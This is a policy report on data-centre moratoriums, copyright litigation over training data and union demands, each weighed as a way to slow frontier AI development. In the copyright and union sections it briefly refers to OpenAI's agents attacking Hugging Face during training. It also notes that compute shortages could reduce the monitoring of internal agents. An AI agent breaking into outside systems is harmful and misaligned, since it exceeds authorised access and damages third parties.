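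Local governments have used whatever powers they have to restrict data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* includes several examples, among them Groton, Connecticut, which began with a one-year moratorium and later banned any data centre larger than 12,500 square feet. Near Detroit, the Ypsilanti utilities authority refused for a year to provide new water and sewer services to data centres. Fortune (2026) reported that the decision blocked a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory. There were more than 500 bans across the country by August, according to Burke's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*.

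### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures, and the industry lost nearly all of them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 measures, of which 40 went in favour of limits. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gave 44 approvals and one defeat. Ballotpedia, as reported in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), counted 46 of 47 in favour of limits for the whole of 2026. The totals differ partly because some cover one day and others the whole year, and partly because journalists published before every town had finished counting. The one exception in all three counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

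Most of the measures were milder than bans, although several outlets described the results as bans. According to National Law Review, the most common type was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 MW, and some rules last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, did adopt bans, with 76 and 77 percent of the vote. A measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

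Slade and colleagues put support for restrictions at 77 percent of the vote, but they count only 265,967 ballots, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure.

Candidates who criticised data centres also did well. Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate statewide moratorium, defeated Abbott in Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers" in an advertisement. Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a federal moratorium. The results do not show that data centres decided these races. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects, and voters had many other reasons to choose a party. Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, warned against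 attributing the results directly to data centres.

### Counting the blocked projects

Reports of how much construction the campaigns have stopped vary widely. Most figures come from two trackers. Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, counted cancellations. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed.

| Tracker and period | Projects | Stated value |
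|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, May 2024 to March 2025 | 6 blocked, 10 delayed | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch, March to June 2025 | 8 blocked, 9 delayed | $98 billion |
| Heatmap, all of 2025 | More than 25 cancelled | More than $50 billion |
| Data Center Watch, January to March 2026 | At least 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |

The counts are compatible if delayed projects are excluded. Eight blocked projects in three months is a rate of 32 a year, close to Heatmap's figure for 2025. The dollar values are further apart because Data Center Watch includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones. One development near Atlanta, delayed by a 180-day county moratorium, accounted for $17 billion of the $98 billion. The quarterly figures also shouldn't be added together, because a project can be delayed in one quarter and blocked or approved in another.

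WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) notes that construction was growing rapidly, so conflicts might have increased only because developers were proposing more sites. More press attention would also raise Data Center Watch's count, since it relies on public documents, including press reports and social media. But organised opposition has clearly spread. By early 2026, the tracker had found 833 opposition groups in 49 states, twice as many as before, according to Platformer (2026).

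Heatmap also found that 40 percent of the projects that met local opposition were cancelled. This is a strong record by the campaigners' own standards, especially for volunteers who usually face a much richer opponent. However, the figure measures only cancellations at particular sites, and the companies may have built the same capacity elsewhere.

### What opponents object to

Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant. The reasons people give are mostly local. Slade and colleagues report that 72 percent of Gallup's respondents cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. Heatmap found that water was the most common reason for opposition in press accounts.

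Andy Masley is a writer in the effective altruism movement who worries about advanced AI and disputes many environmental claims about data centres. He points to a Heatmap poll that let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Very few gave a reason that resembled the AI safety movement's concerns. This suggests that most of them did not oppose data centres as a way to stop AI, though they would not necessarily reject those concerns.

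The evidence for their two main complaints is uneven. On water, campaigners cite figures like those in the Center for Earth Ethics' *New York Weighs Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026), which says that a single data centre can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people and that AI data centres nationally could consume 720 billion gallons a year by 2028. According to Understanding AI, however, data centres use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure. Masley calls much of the press coverage misleading, citing an influential article whose headline suggested that a data centre's water use had dried up people's taps, when the story was about the effects of building it.

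The two sides are partly measuring different things. The author converts 720 billion gallons a year to about 2 billion a day. Americans withdraw roughly 320 billion gallons a day for all purposes, so the national share would be about 0.6 percent. The share of water consumed would be higher but still modest, since power plants return most of what they withdraw to rivers. The local share can be much larger. At 100 gallons per person a day, a city of 50,000 uses 5 million gallons, about six times what the residents of a township like Howell use. Few data centres need that much. Where one does, the effect depends on the local supply and the type of cooling, and residents are right to ask about it.

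The complaint about electricity is stronger. The same campaign source projects that AI data centres will use 300 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, around 7 percent of what the United States now consumes. Utilities have to build power lines and substations for them, and Understanding AI accepts that utilities sometimes pass the cost on to all customers. Microsoft and others have promised to cover the costs they cause, but the promises are voluntary. A rule about who pays for grid upgrades would therefore address a real problem, although fuel prices and old equipment also affect bills, so data centres may not be the cause of any particular increase.

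That is also the kind of remedy Shulman predicted. Most of November's measures set limits on power, size or the approval process, and National Law Review advises developers that they may be able to meet the concerns by paying for infrastructure or generating power on site. But Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, is a key backer of the Sanders bill, which ties construction to the safety of AI products. The bill goes well beyond the group's own complaint, and Ellen expected environmental groups to support such measures. The group has not yet had to choose between the bill and a good offer on water and power.

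### Relocation

Whether these campaigns slow the development of dangerous AI depends first on whether rejected projects are built elsewhere. After a developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project about a hundred miles away in Stokes County. The AI Now Institute describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it would affect the same air and water. Neither case clearly reduced total compute.

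Masley thinks this is the normal result. He says all the data centre buildings of 2028 would together cover about as much ground as Disney World, so land is plentiful, and counties that want the tax revenue compete for projects that others reject. His impression is that AI companies seldom fight local opponents and spend little on it relative to their revenue, which he takes as a sign that they are not very worried. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 on the November measures. Both could be true, because the campaigners had very little money.

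Economists and trade groups make similar arguments. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* argues that if one state refuses data centres, another will build them. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* makes the same point about AI, which doesn't depend on where the computers are. The size of individual projects supports these arguments. According to Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard ’round the world*, Meta enlarged its planned site in Louisiana from 2 GW to 5 GW the day before New York's order. The added 3 GW equals 60 data centres at New York's 50 MW threshold.

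Forkast reported that industry associations warned New York's pause would send investment to Virginia, Texas and Georgia. That argument gets weaker as more places refuse data centres. Texas has since stopped connecting them to its grid and elected a governor who wants a full moratorium. In Georgia, voters angry about power bills gave Democrats two seats on the state's utility commission in 2025, and at least one county has imposed a moratorium. If the most welcoming states all refuse data centres, developers will have to accept worse sites, wait longer for power or build abroad.

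Companies can build data centres abroad instead, but they face risks there too. OpenAI announced a 1 GW data centre in the United Arab Emirates in July 2025. In April 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video that showed the site and threatened to attack technology targets in the region, according to *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute that opposes moratoriums, worries that they will push investment overseas anyway. From an alignment point of view, such a move could leave total compute unchanged and put some of it beyond the reach of American regulators.

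### Existing capacity, training and power

A halt on construction would leave existing data centres running. State law often protects approved projects as well, so much new capacity would keep opening during a local or state moratorium. Brookings notes that slower construction will not stop the demand for computing. Existing sites therefore become more valuable, and companies that already own large data centres might gain from a moratorium because newer competitors would struggle to catch up.

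The effect of a shortage on AI research would depend on how companies divide their compute between training and inference. Masley estimates that frontier training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. He concludes that the restrictions mostly affect inference. AI would become slower and more expensive for ordinary people, and they would have less direct experience of what the models can do, while the training runs he fears went ahead.

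Many data centres can handle both training and inference, so a company that runs short of capacity must decide which to cut. It could protect training to stay ahead, or inference because customers pay for it. Training also needs a lot of inference, because every attempt at a task in reinforcement learning means running the model, and companies that use AI agents for their own research need inference for that too. A general shortage of capacity could therefore slow frontier development even if no campaign ever affected a training campus.

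Halting construction could also make safety work more expensive. Monitoring internal agents takes compute, so a company short of compute would have another reason to monitor less, unless a regulator required the monitoring.

Electricity, rather than land, is probably the scarcest input. Frontier campuses need so much of it that only some grids can supply them, and their expensive chips earn nothing until they are connected. The Texas pause may therefore matter more than hundreds of town bans, because it applies to both large and small sites in a state where companies had planned to build on a huge scale. But companies could get around it by using on-site gas turbines, which would add to the pollution that many campaigners are trying to prevent.

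### How much delay a ban might cause

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has estimated that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who reports the figure, adds that it assumes nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere. He thinks the real delay would be shorter because relocation is common. He does not give the inputs to the estimate.

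The following model is the author's and not Narayanan's. Suppose that companies add compute at a steady pace, and that a ban removes a share *s* of one year's additions worldwide. Suppose also that a fraction *c* of AI progress depends on adding compute, while the rest comes from better algorithms and continues as before. The delay is then

delay = length of the ban × *s* × *c*.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a delay of 5 to 10 hours means that *s* × *c* is between 0.06 and 0.11 percent. If half of progress depends on new compute, the state would account for roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the compute added worldwide. That share might be right for a state where companies build few data centres, but it can't be right for Texas.

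The table applies the formula to three one-year bans. The shares are assumptions chosen to show the range, and 75 percent is a guess at the American share of new AI compute.

| Ban covers | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state (*s* = 0.2%) | 4 hours | 9 hours | 18 hours |
| A leading state (*s* = 10%) | 9 days | 18 days | 37 days |
| The whole United States (*s* = 75%) | 2 months | 4½ months | 9 months |

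A national ban is not comparable to a ban in a small state, even for someone equally pessimistic about how much compute matters. Opponents of a national moratorium seem to agree. Koopman and Frazier write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that pausing data centres amounts to pausing AI, although they deny that this would buy time for safety. Masley says he could be wrong about the whole campaign if it led to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. He also worries that voters might accept a moratorium as a substitute for regulating the models themselves.

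The model leaves out several factors. Data centres take a long time to build, so most of the delay would come after the ban began, and some of it after the ban ended. Three other factors would shorten the delay. Companies would probably try to catch up when construction resumed. Hardware could accumulate during the ban, because local campaigns have mostly not targeted the factories that make servers and electrical equipment. Some blocked projects would move abroad unless export controls stopped them. The delay would be longer if the moratorium lasted until Congress passed several laws that are hard to pass, which could take much more than a year.

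Even a delay of several months might not be a clear gain. Four and a half months would use up most of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimate. The bill's export controls would slow China to the extent that it depends on American hardware, but they could not stop Chinese firms from making their own chips. The bill also doesn't require companies to spend the delay on alignment research.

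### A construction moratorium and a compute cap

A compute cap is the alignment measure most like a halt on data centres, since both restrict hardware. The table uses the five questions to show how New York's order and the federal bill differ from MIRI's draft treaty.

| Question | New York's order | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | MIRI's compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm does it target? | The costs and pollution of large data centres | Job losses, higher bills, climate damage and threats to humanity | Loss of control over superintelligence |
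| At what stage does it act? | Before construction | During construction and upgrades, then at product release | During training |
| What does it limit? | New sites of 50 MW or more | New or upgraded AI data centres, and hardware exports | The size of training runs, unmonitored chips and some research |
| What would satisfy its backers? | State standards for data centres | Laws on AI products, workers and data centres | Good evidence that developers can build superintelligence safely |
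| Does it hold if a developer moves? | No, it ends at the state border | Partly, through export controls | Yes, if the United States, China and other countries enforce it |

In practice, a construction moratorium and MIRI's cap differ most in what they let companies do with the computers they already have. A moratorium limits total computing capacity but not its use, so a company could put all its existing chips into one very long training run and still comply. MIRI's cap would forbid that run on old and new chips alike.

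The thresholds also differ widely, because grid operators and alignment advocates worry about different quantities. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. By this report's calculation, a data centre just under the common 25 MW ballot limit could run about 18,000 of them. At half their peak speed, they would reach MIRI's prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 31 hours. An existing 1 GW site could do it in less than an hour. The 16 chips that MIRI would let people hold without monitoring draw about a thousandth of the power that the ballot measures allow.

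Local limits could make a compute cap harder to enforce. Masley points out that regulators are lucky that frontier training now needs a few gigantic campuses, which are hard to hide. Rules that apply only above 25 or 50 MW give developers a reason to spread their computers over many smaller sites, and inspectors would have more places to find and check. The federal bill avoids some of this problem by covering any site that a company uses for AI at scale.

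The bill would also create part of the inspection system that a cap needs. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, and would have to publish a report every quarter on each AI data centre. The Senate bill lists eleven subjects for these reports, including water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. Energy use would give a rough idea of how much compute a site has, but the list includes neither the number of chips nor the training runs on them. The bill's environmental backers could add those two items without giving up anything they want, and regulators would then have the information they need to tell whether a company is training a more capable model.

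## Consent and payment for training data

Developers of frontier models train them on text, pictures and recordings, much of which they have copied from websites and books without asking the people who made it. Authors, artists, musicians and news publishers have filed dozens of lawsuits in response, one of which has already cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Ellen wanted AI safety funders to support this kind of legal action.

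### Four demands

Creators often call the copying theft, but they want different things done about it. Visual artists press hardest for consent before training. Under an opt-in rule, a company could use a picture only if the artist had agreed. A weaker opt-out rule would let it use anything whose owner had not objected. After digital artists protested on the portfolio site ArtStation in 2022, LessWrong readers debated the artists' aims under the post *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. One commenter said they had never heard visual artists ask for a complete ban on training with copyrighted work. According to the commenter, artists wanted training to be opt-in, paid or both, and they wanted the treatment musicians already got because the music industry had enforced its copyrights more aggressively.

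News publishers mainly want payment. A New York Times spokesman said AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for content, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

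Others demand credit for their work. Two media companies accuse OpenAI of removing copyright management information, such as authors' names and titles, from articles it used to train ChatGPT. A federal appeals court revived their claims on 4 December 2026 (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*), but the companies have not yet won the case.

Authors and privacy organisations also ask for deletion. A company that has finished training loses little by deleting the copied files, but deleting the model that learned from them would waste the whole training run. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models that the company had developed with users' pictures.

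Privacy organisations object to the use of personal data, so their claims also cover people who have never published anything for money. In 2025 the Austrian group noyb told Meta to ask European users for permission before training on their Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta only let them opt out. That May a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training, so Meta could go on using public posts by adults who had not opted out.

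### The creators' case

The creators mainly argue that their work makes the models valuable and that the companies knew this. Some of the best evidence comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a suit by the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic came to value books like theirs most highly for their creative expression, because customers wanted its Claude models to write well. The company could have bought the books from many sellers, but it downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog".

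Creators also argue that AI products take their customers. Lawyers for the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, support this with passages they selected from internal documents written by the companies' staff. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* quotes the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. Microsoft found that people clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83 to 93 percent less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its search engine. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'* quotes a memo in which a Microsoft research director called the practice "the largest theft of labor in human history". He also warned that the company was undermining the suppliers its models depended on.

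Alsup was not persuaded by the argument about competition, which he compared to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more rival authors. Another California judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected the comparison two days later because one person using an AI product can produce countless competing works with very little time or effort. Chhabria's argument is stronger, because the comparison with schools leaves out the scale of the competition, which is what threatens authors' incomes. But lost income is a reason to pay authors and does not by itself give each of them a veto over training.

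Paying for training data is also difficult in practice, because a developer would need to find and bargain with millions of owners, any of whom could hold out for more money. Patently-O's *Anthropic Settles the Authors' Class Action on Training Data* (2025) suggests a collective or statutory licence, in which developers pay into a common scheme and may use every work it covers, perhaps with a right to opt out. This would give creators an income but less control over their work, so an artist who wants no part in AI would still have a reason to object.

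### American court rulings

American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. Courts are more lenient if the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

Alsup treated Anthropic's training and its book collection as separate uses. He ruled that training was highly transformative and a fair use, partly because the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought, as long as it destroyed the paper copies and did not share the scans. But he ruled that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated files, even if it later used some of them for training.

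This last part of the ruling exposed Anthropic to damages, which American law sets at $750 to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* multiplies these amounts by the 482,460 books covered to get a range of about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, which is four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum.

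A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). About 350 authors had opted out, some hoping to win more in their own suits. The Los Angeles Times's *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) quotes Bartz, who called the result "an important first step" towards accountability. The settlement is the largest known recovery in an American copyright case.

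The settlement did not give authors control over future models. It also did not give Anthropic a licence for future training, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), published by the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. Authors can still sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. The company must destroy the pirated files and copies made from them, but it certified that it had used none of that material in its commercial models, so Claude was unaffected. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic can keep training on books it buys, including used copies, whose sale earns the authors nothing.

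Other judges have been less favourable to developers. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it lacked evidence of harm to their market. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that he limited the decision to those authors and expected companies to generally have to pay. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. The court found harm to a developing market for licensing such summaries as training data. Alsup had assumed that a similar market for books could develop, but held that the law did not entitle authors to it.

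A market for training licences may never develop if training is fair use, because developers then don't need licences. But if courts protect that possible market, training without a licence harms it, which makes the training unfair. The Third Circuit left some room for Alsup's approach by noting that ROSS's tool did not generate new text.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers have since joined the case. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. If a court awarded the $750 minimum for each work, damages would total $8.1 billion. Both sides asked the judge to decide the question of fair use without a trial. That request was still pending in late November 2026, and OpenAI can continue training in the meantime.

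The Trump administration filed a brief supporting OpenAI on 1 September, citing national security and scientific progress, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It argued that training was probably fair but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. If the judge agreed, publishers could win money for articles used in chatbot answers without changing how OpenAI trains its models.

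### European and British rulings

Under a European Union copyright exception for text and data mining, a company may copy works it can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out by reserving the rights. The EU's highest court is considering how this applies to AI in *Like Company v. Google*, a case brought by a press publisher. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he thought the exception would in principle cover the training of language models, but that the court should not decide the question in this case because nobody had shown that Google trained its model on the publisher's articles. His opinion doesn't bind the court. If the judges adopt his reading of the exception, developers will be able to train on anything lawfully accessible whose owner has not opted out.

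In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because it found that the model did not store copies of the photographs, although Getty won a narrow point about its trademarks. The judge later let Getty appeal on the copyright question. Unless a higher court disagrees, a developer can train a model abroad and offer it to British customers.

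A Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about stored copies in the same month. It ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, after finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and so contained copies of them. If a model contains copies of the works, an order to destroy infringing copies might cover the model as well as the files.

### Experiments with permitted data

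How much such rules would limit the capability of AI systems depends on how much worse models perform when trained only on permitted material. In 2025 a team led by Nikhil Kandpal released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute. The Common Pile models tended to do better on tests of knowledge and programming and worse on tests of everyday common sense.

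Dongyang Fan and colleagues examined a milder restriction in the same year. Many websites publish a file listing pages that automated programs, called crawlers, should not copy. Fan's team trained models with 1.5 billion weights, with and without pages from sites that had opted out. As of January 2025, the gap in general knowledge between the two sets of models was close to zero. Models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the researchers also removed major publishers' content.

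Both results help the creators' case because they suggest that developers could respect an opt-out and still build useful models. They also give people less reason to hope that an opt-out will slow AI down.

Neither experiment comes close to the scale of a frontier model. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so the larger Common Pile run used about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 used nearly 50 times as much. Data might also run out at a larger scale. At about four bytes per token, the Common Pile holds around 2 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times improves a model almost as much as training on new text. Four passes over the Common Pile would therefore be worth at most 8 trillion tokens, less than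 a quarter of Qwen3's total.

An opt-in rule could therefore limit frontier pretraining if developers had no other sources. But the Common Pile doesn't contain all openly licensed text, and no one has published an experiment of this kind at frontier scale.

### Substitutes

Developers have other sources. They can buy licences from publishers, as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have done, according to the head of a licensing group quoted by Digiday. They can also train on what their own users write, as Shulman expected, and under the Cologne decision a company may not even need the users' active agreement. Training on users' writing favours companies that already have many users.

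A third source is synthetic data, text generated by one AI model to train another. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that quality deteriorates over several generations when models are trained on earlier models' unfiltered output. Developers can reduce the problem by checking the text and mixing it with human writing. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers, so reinforcement learning can improve a model on these tasks without new books or articles.

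Synthetic data still raises the question of consent if the model that generated it was trained on unlicensed work. A strict rule would have to specify whether permission is needed at every step back to the original human text. If the rule ignored the earlier steps, today's developers could keep benefiting from the kind of copying it forbade new competitors to do.

Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples and on electricity for additional training. A rich company can therefore make up for some missing text by spending more money, including on compute.

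### The cost of paying creators

Around the time Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement, in August 2025, it put its annual revenue above $5 billion, based on its sales at the time. At $5 billion a year, the settlement equaled between three and four months' revenue. The following month, Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors, almost nine times the settlement. Its revenue has grown severalfold since. At $50 billion a year, it would earn the same amount in about 11 days.

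The table applies two prices to larger collections. Alsup wrote that training one model requires hundreds of thousands of books if they form a small part of the data and millions if they are all of it. The $10 price for a used book is the author's assumption and excludes the cost of scanning.

| Source of books | Cost | Share of $5 billion revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
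| 5 million used books at $10 | $50 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| The books in the settlement at about $3,000 | $1.5 billion | 30% | 3% |
| 5 million books at $3,000 | $15 billion | 300% | 30% |

No developer would agree to license books at the settlement price while it can legally buy and scan used copies for a few dollars each. At that price, a licence for millions of books would be a serious expense even for a large developer, particularly if it had to pay every year. Alsup's ruling leaves authors with little bargaining power as long as other courts follow it. A victory for the New York Times could strengthen publishers' position considerably.

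High fees would also affect developers unequally. Patently-O points out that companies with large cash reserves can afford settlements of this size. A start-up might not survive one, so expensive data could reduce the number of companies developing frontier models without slowing the leading ones much.

### Effects on alignment

*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* warns that data restrictions could make alignment harder. Models learn much about human values by imitating human writing. If the law allowed training only on very old or permissively licensed work, models would learn from a narrower group of people, and researchers might lose data they needed for alignment.

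Commenters on the post disagreed. One thought stricter copyright would not take away the most useful data for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, because most of it was not public. Another argued that the harm to alignment research should be compared with the harm to work on more capable models. The near-zero gap that Fan's team measured suggests that opt-outs at 2025 levels remove little general knowledge, but neither that experiment nor the Common Pile tested whether models became easier or harder to align.

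Lawsuits may help alignment more directly by making internal documents public. The public has learned a good deal about OpenAI and Microsoft from the New York Times' filings. In another case, however, Anthropic took back a spreadsheet of its training data that it had given to the authors' lawyers, and it was still disputing their right to it when Alsup ruled. A law requiring developers to keep an inspectable record of their training data would help creators check whether a company had used their work. Safety auditors could use the same record to look for dangerous material, or for test questions that a model had already seen.

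The answers to the five questions depend largely on whether creators win a paid licence or a strict consent rule. A licence addresses lost income and would satisfy many publishers and authors, but it only raises the price of data, so a company that paid could train as large a model as it liked. A strict opt-in rule addresses creators' loss of control over their work. It would also limit the supply of data, because some artists would refuse at any price. It would restrict companies most if it covered synthetic data derived from unlicensed work and required them to delete models trained in violation of it. Either measure would apply during training, earlier than a rule about release, but neither would regulate how a model behaves. OpenAI's agents could have broken into Hugging Face even if they had been trained only on licensed text.

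Both remedies are weak when developers move training to another country, as Getty's experience in Britain shows. To address this, the EU's AI Act expects developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe to respect European opt-outs wherever they train. A developer could still avoid the rule by keeping a model out of the European market and using it for its own research elsewhere.

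## Workers' control over how AI is used

Unions mostly object to how employers use AI models, whereas artists and publishers object to how companies build them. Unions want a say in which tasks AI takes over and whether employers may use it to monitor staff.

Workers' interests in AI differ. Drivers, office staff and performers may lose work to it or be managed by it. Data workers, who are often poorly paid, label the text and images used to train models. Construction workers earn good wages building new data centres. Researchers and engineers at AI companies build the models, and some of them want the whole industry to slow down.

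### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a programme with eight priorities, is a good guide to American unions' demands. The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members. It wants employers to negotiate with unions before introducing AI, give notice of job cuts, and help people who lose their jobs with income and retraining. A human would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal against decisions on pay, discipline and dismissal. Employers would need workers' consent to collect their data. Companies would have to test AI systems before and during use, and they would be liable if the systems harmed workers or the public.

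None of these demands would slow or cap the development of more capable AI, but two could help alignment a little. Liability gives AI companies a reason to sell systems that behave as intended. The federation also wants to protect whistleblowers who report harmful uses of AI. If that protection covered staff who report dangerous behaviour during training, outsiders would be more likely to hear about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

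Liz Shuler, the federation's president, focuses mainly on surveillance and automated management. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), she presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers in which 95 percent wanted a human to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay. Ninety-four percent thought employers should tell workers when AI is monitoring them, but only 7 percent said their own employer had done so. The federation ran the survey itself, and few respondents were likely to favor automated decisions about firing. The 7 percent figure is more informative, although some employers may not have used AI monitoring.

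In April 2026 Shuler and other union leaders appeared with Bernie Sanders in Washington. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* quotes her calling the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". The union leaders wanted different remedies. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted workers to get a fair share of the profits and has been pressing for a 32-hour week. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, has called for a federal rule that robotaxis carry a human safety driver. Sanders was seeking support for his moratorium on data centres, which Shuler later declined to back. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labour, told Understanding AI that unions have no single policy aim comparable to a pause or a halt on construction.

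The federation's approach has support in both parties. FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House* reports that a Democratic senator and a Republican representative wrote to the Trump administration asking it to follow the AFL-CIO's principles. In a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, the federation and its allies also told Congress that federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stricter rules.

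### AI terms in film and television contracts

The Writers Guild of America and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and their contracts show what a strong union can win on the issue.

Under the writers' contract, AI cannot be a writer, and the text it produces counts as neither literary material nor source material. Rewriting a script usually pays less than writing an original one, so without this rule a studio could generate a poor draft and hire someone to fix it at the lower rate. The rule gives that writer the pay and credit due for original work. A studio must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI models on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

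The actors' contract deals mainly with digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or appearance. If a studio makes a replica during an actor's job, it must get the actor's consent and give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. It must then pay the actor for the days they would otherwise have worked. A studio that builds a replica from existing recordings also needs consent, but the actor negotiates the price. For an invented performer who resembles no real person, the studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for video games also lets actors suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies can't use their replicas to break it.

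These were substantial gains by the unions' own standards. But the contracts bind only the employers that sign them, and most companies that develop frontier models have not. The contracts also expire, and the 2023 agreements for writers and actors ran until May and June 2026, when the AI terms came up for negotiation again.

### Laws for workers without a union

Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and at private companies only about one in seventeen does. Unions therefore ask states for laws that also protect nonunion workers. California's legislature passed a bill on automated management in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad. In February 2026, Shuler went to Sacramento to support Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state's union federation. The Los Angeles Times' *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* (2026) reported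 that Gonzalez accused Newsom of leaving unions out of discussions about AI. Later that year, California adopted a law that bars employers from dismissing a worker based solely on an AI's decision.

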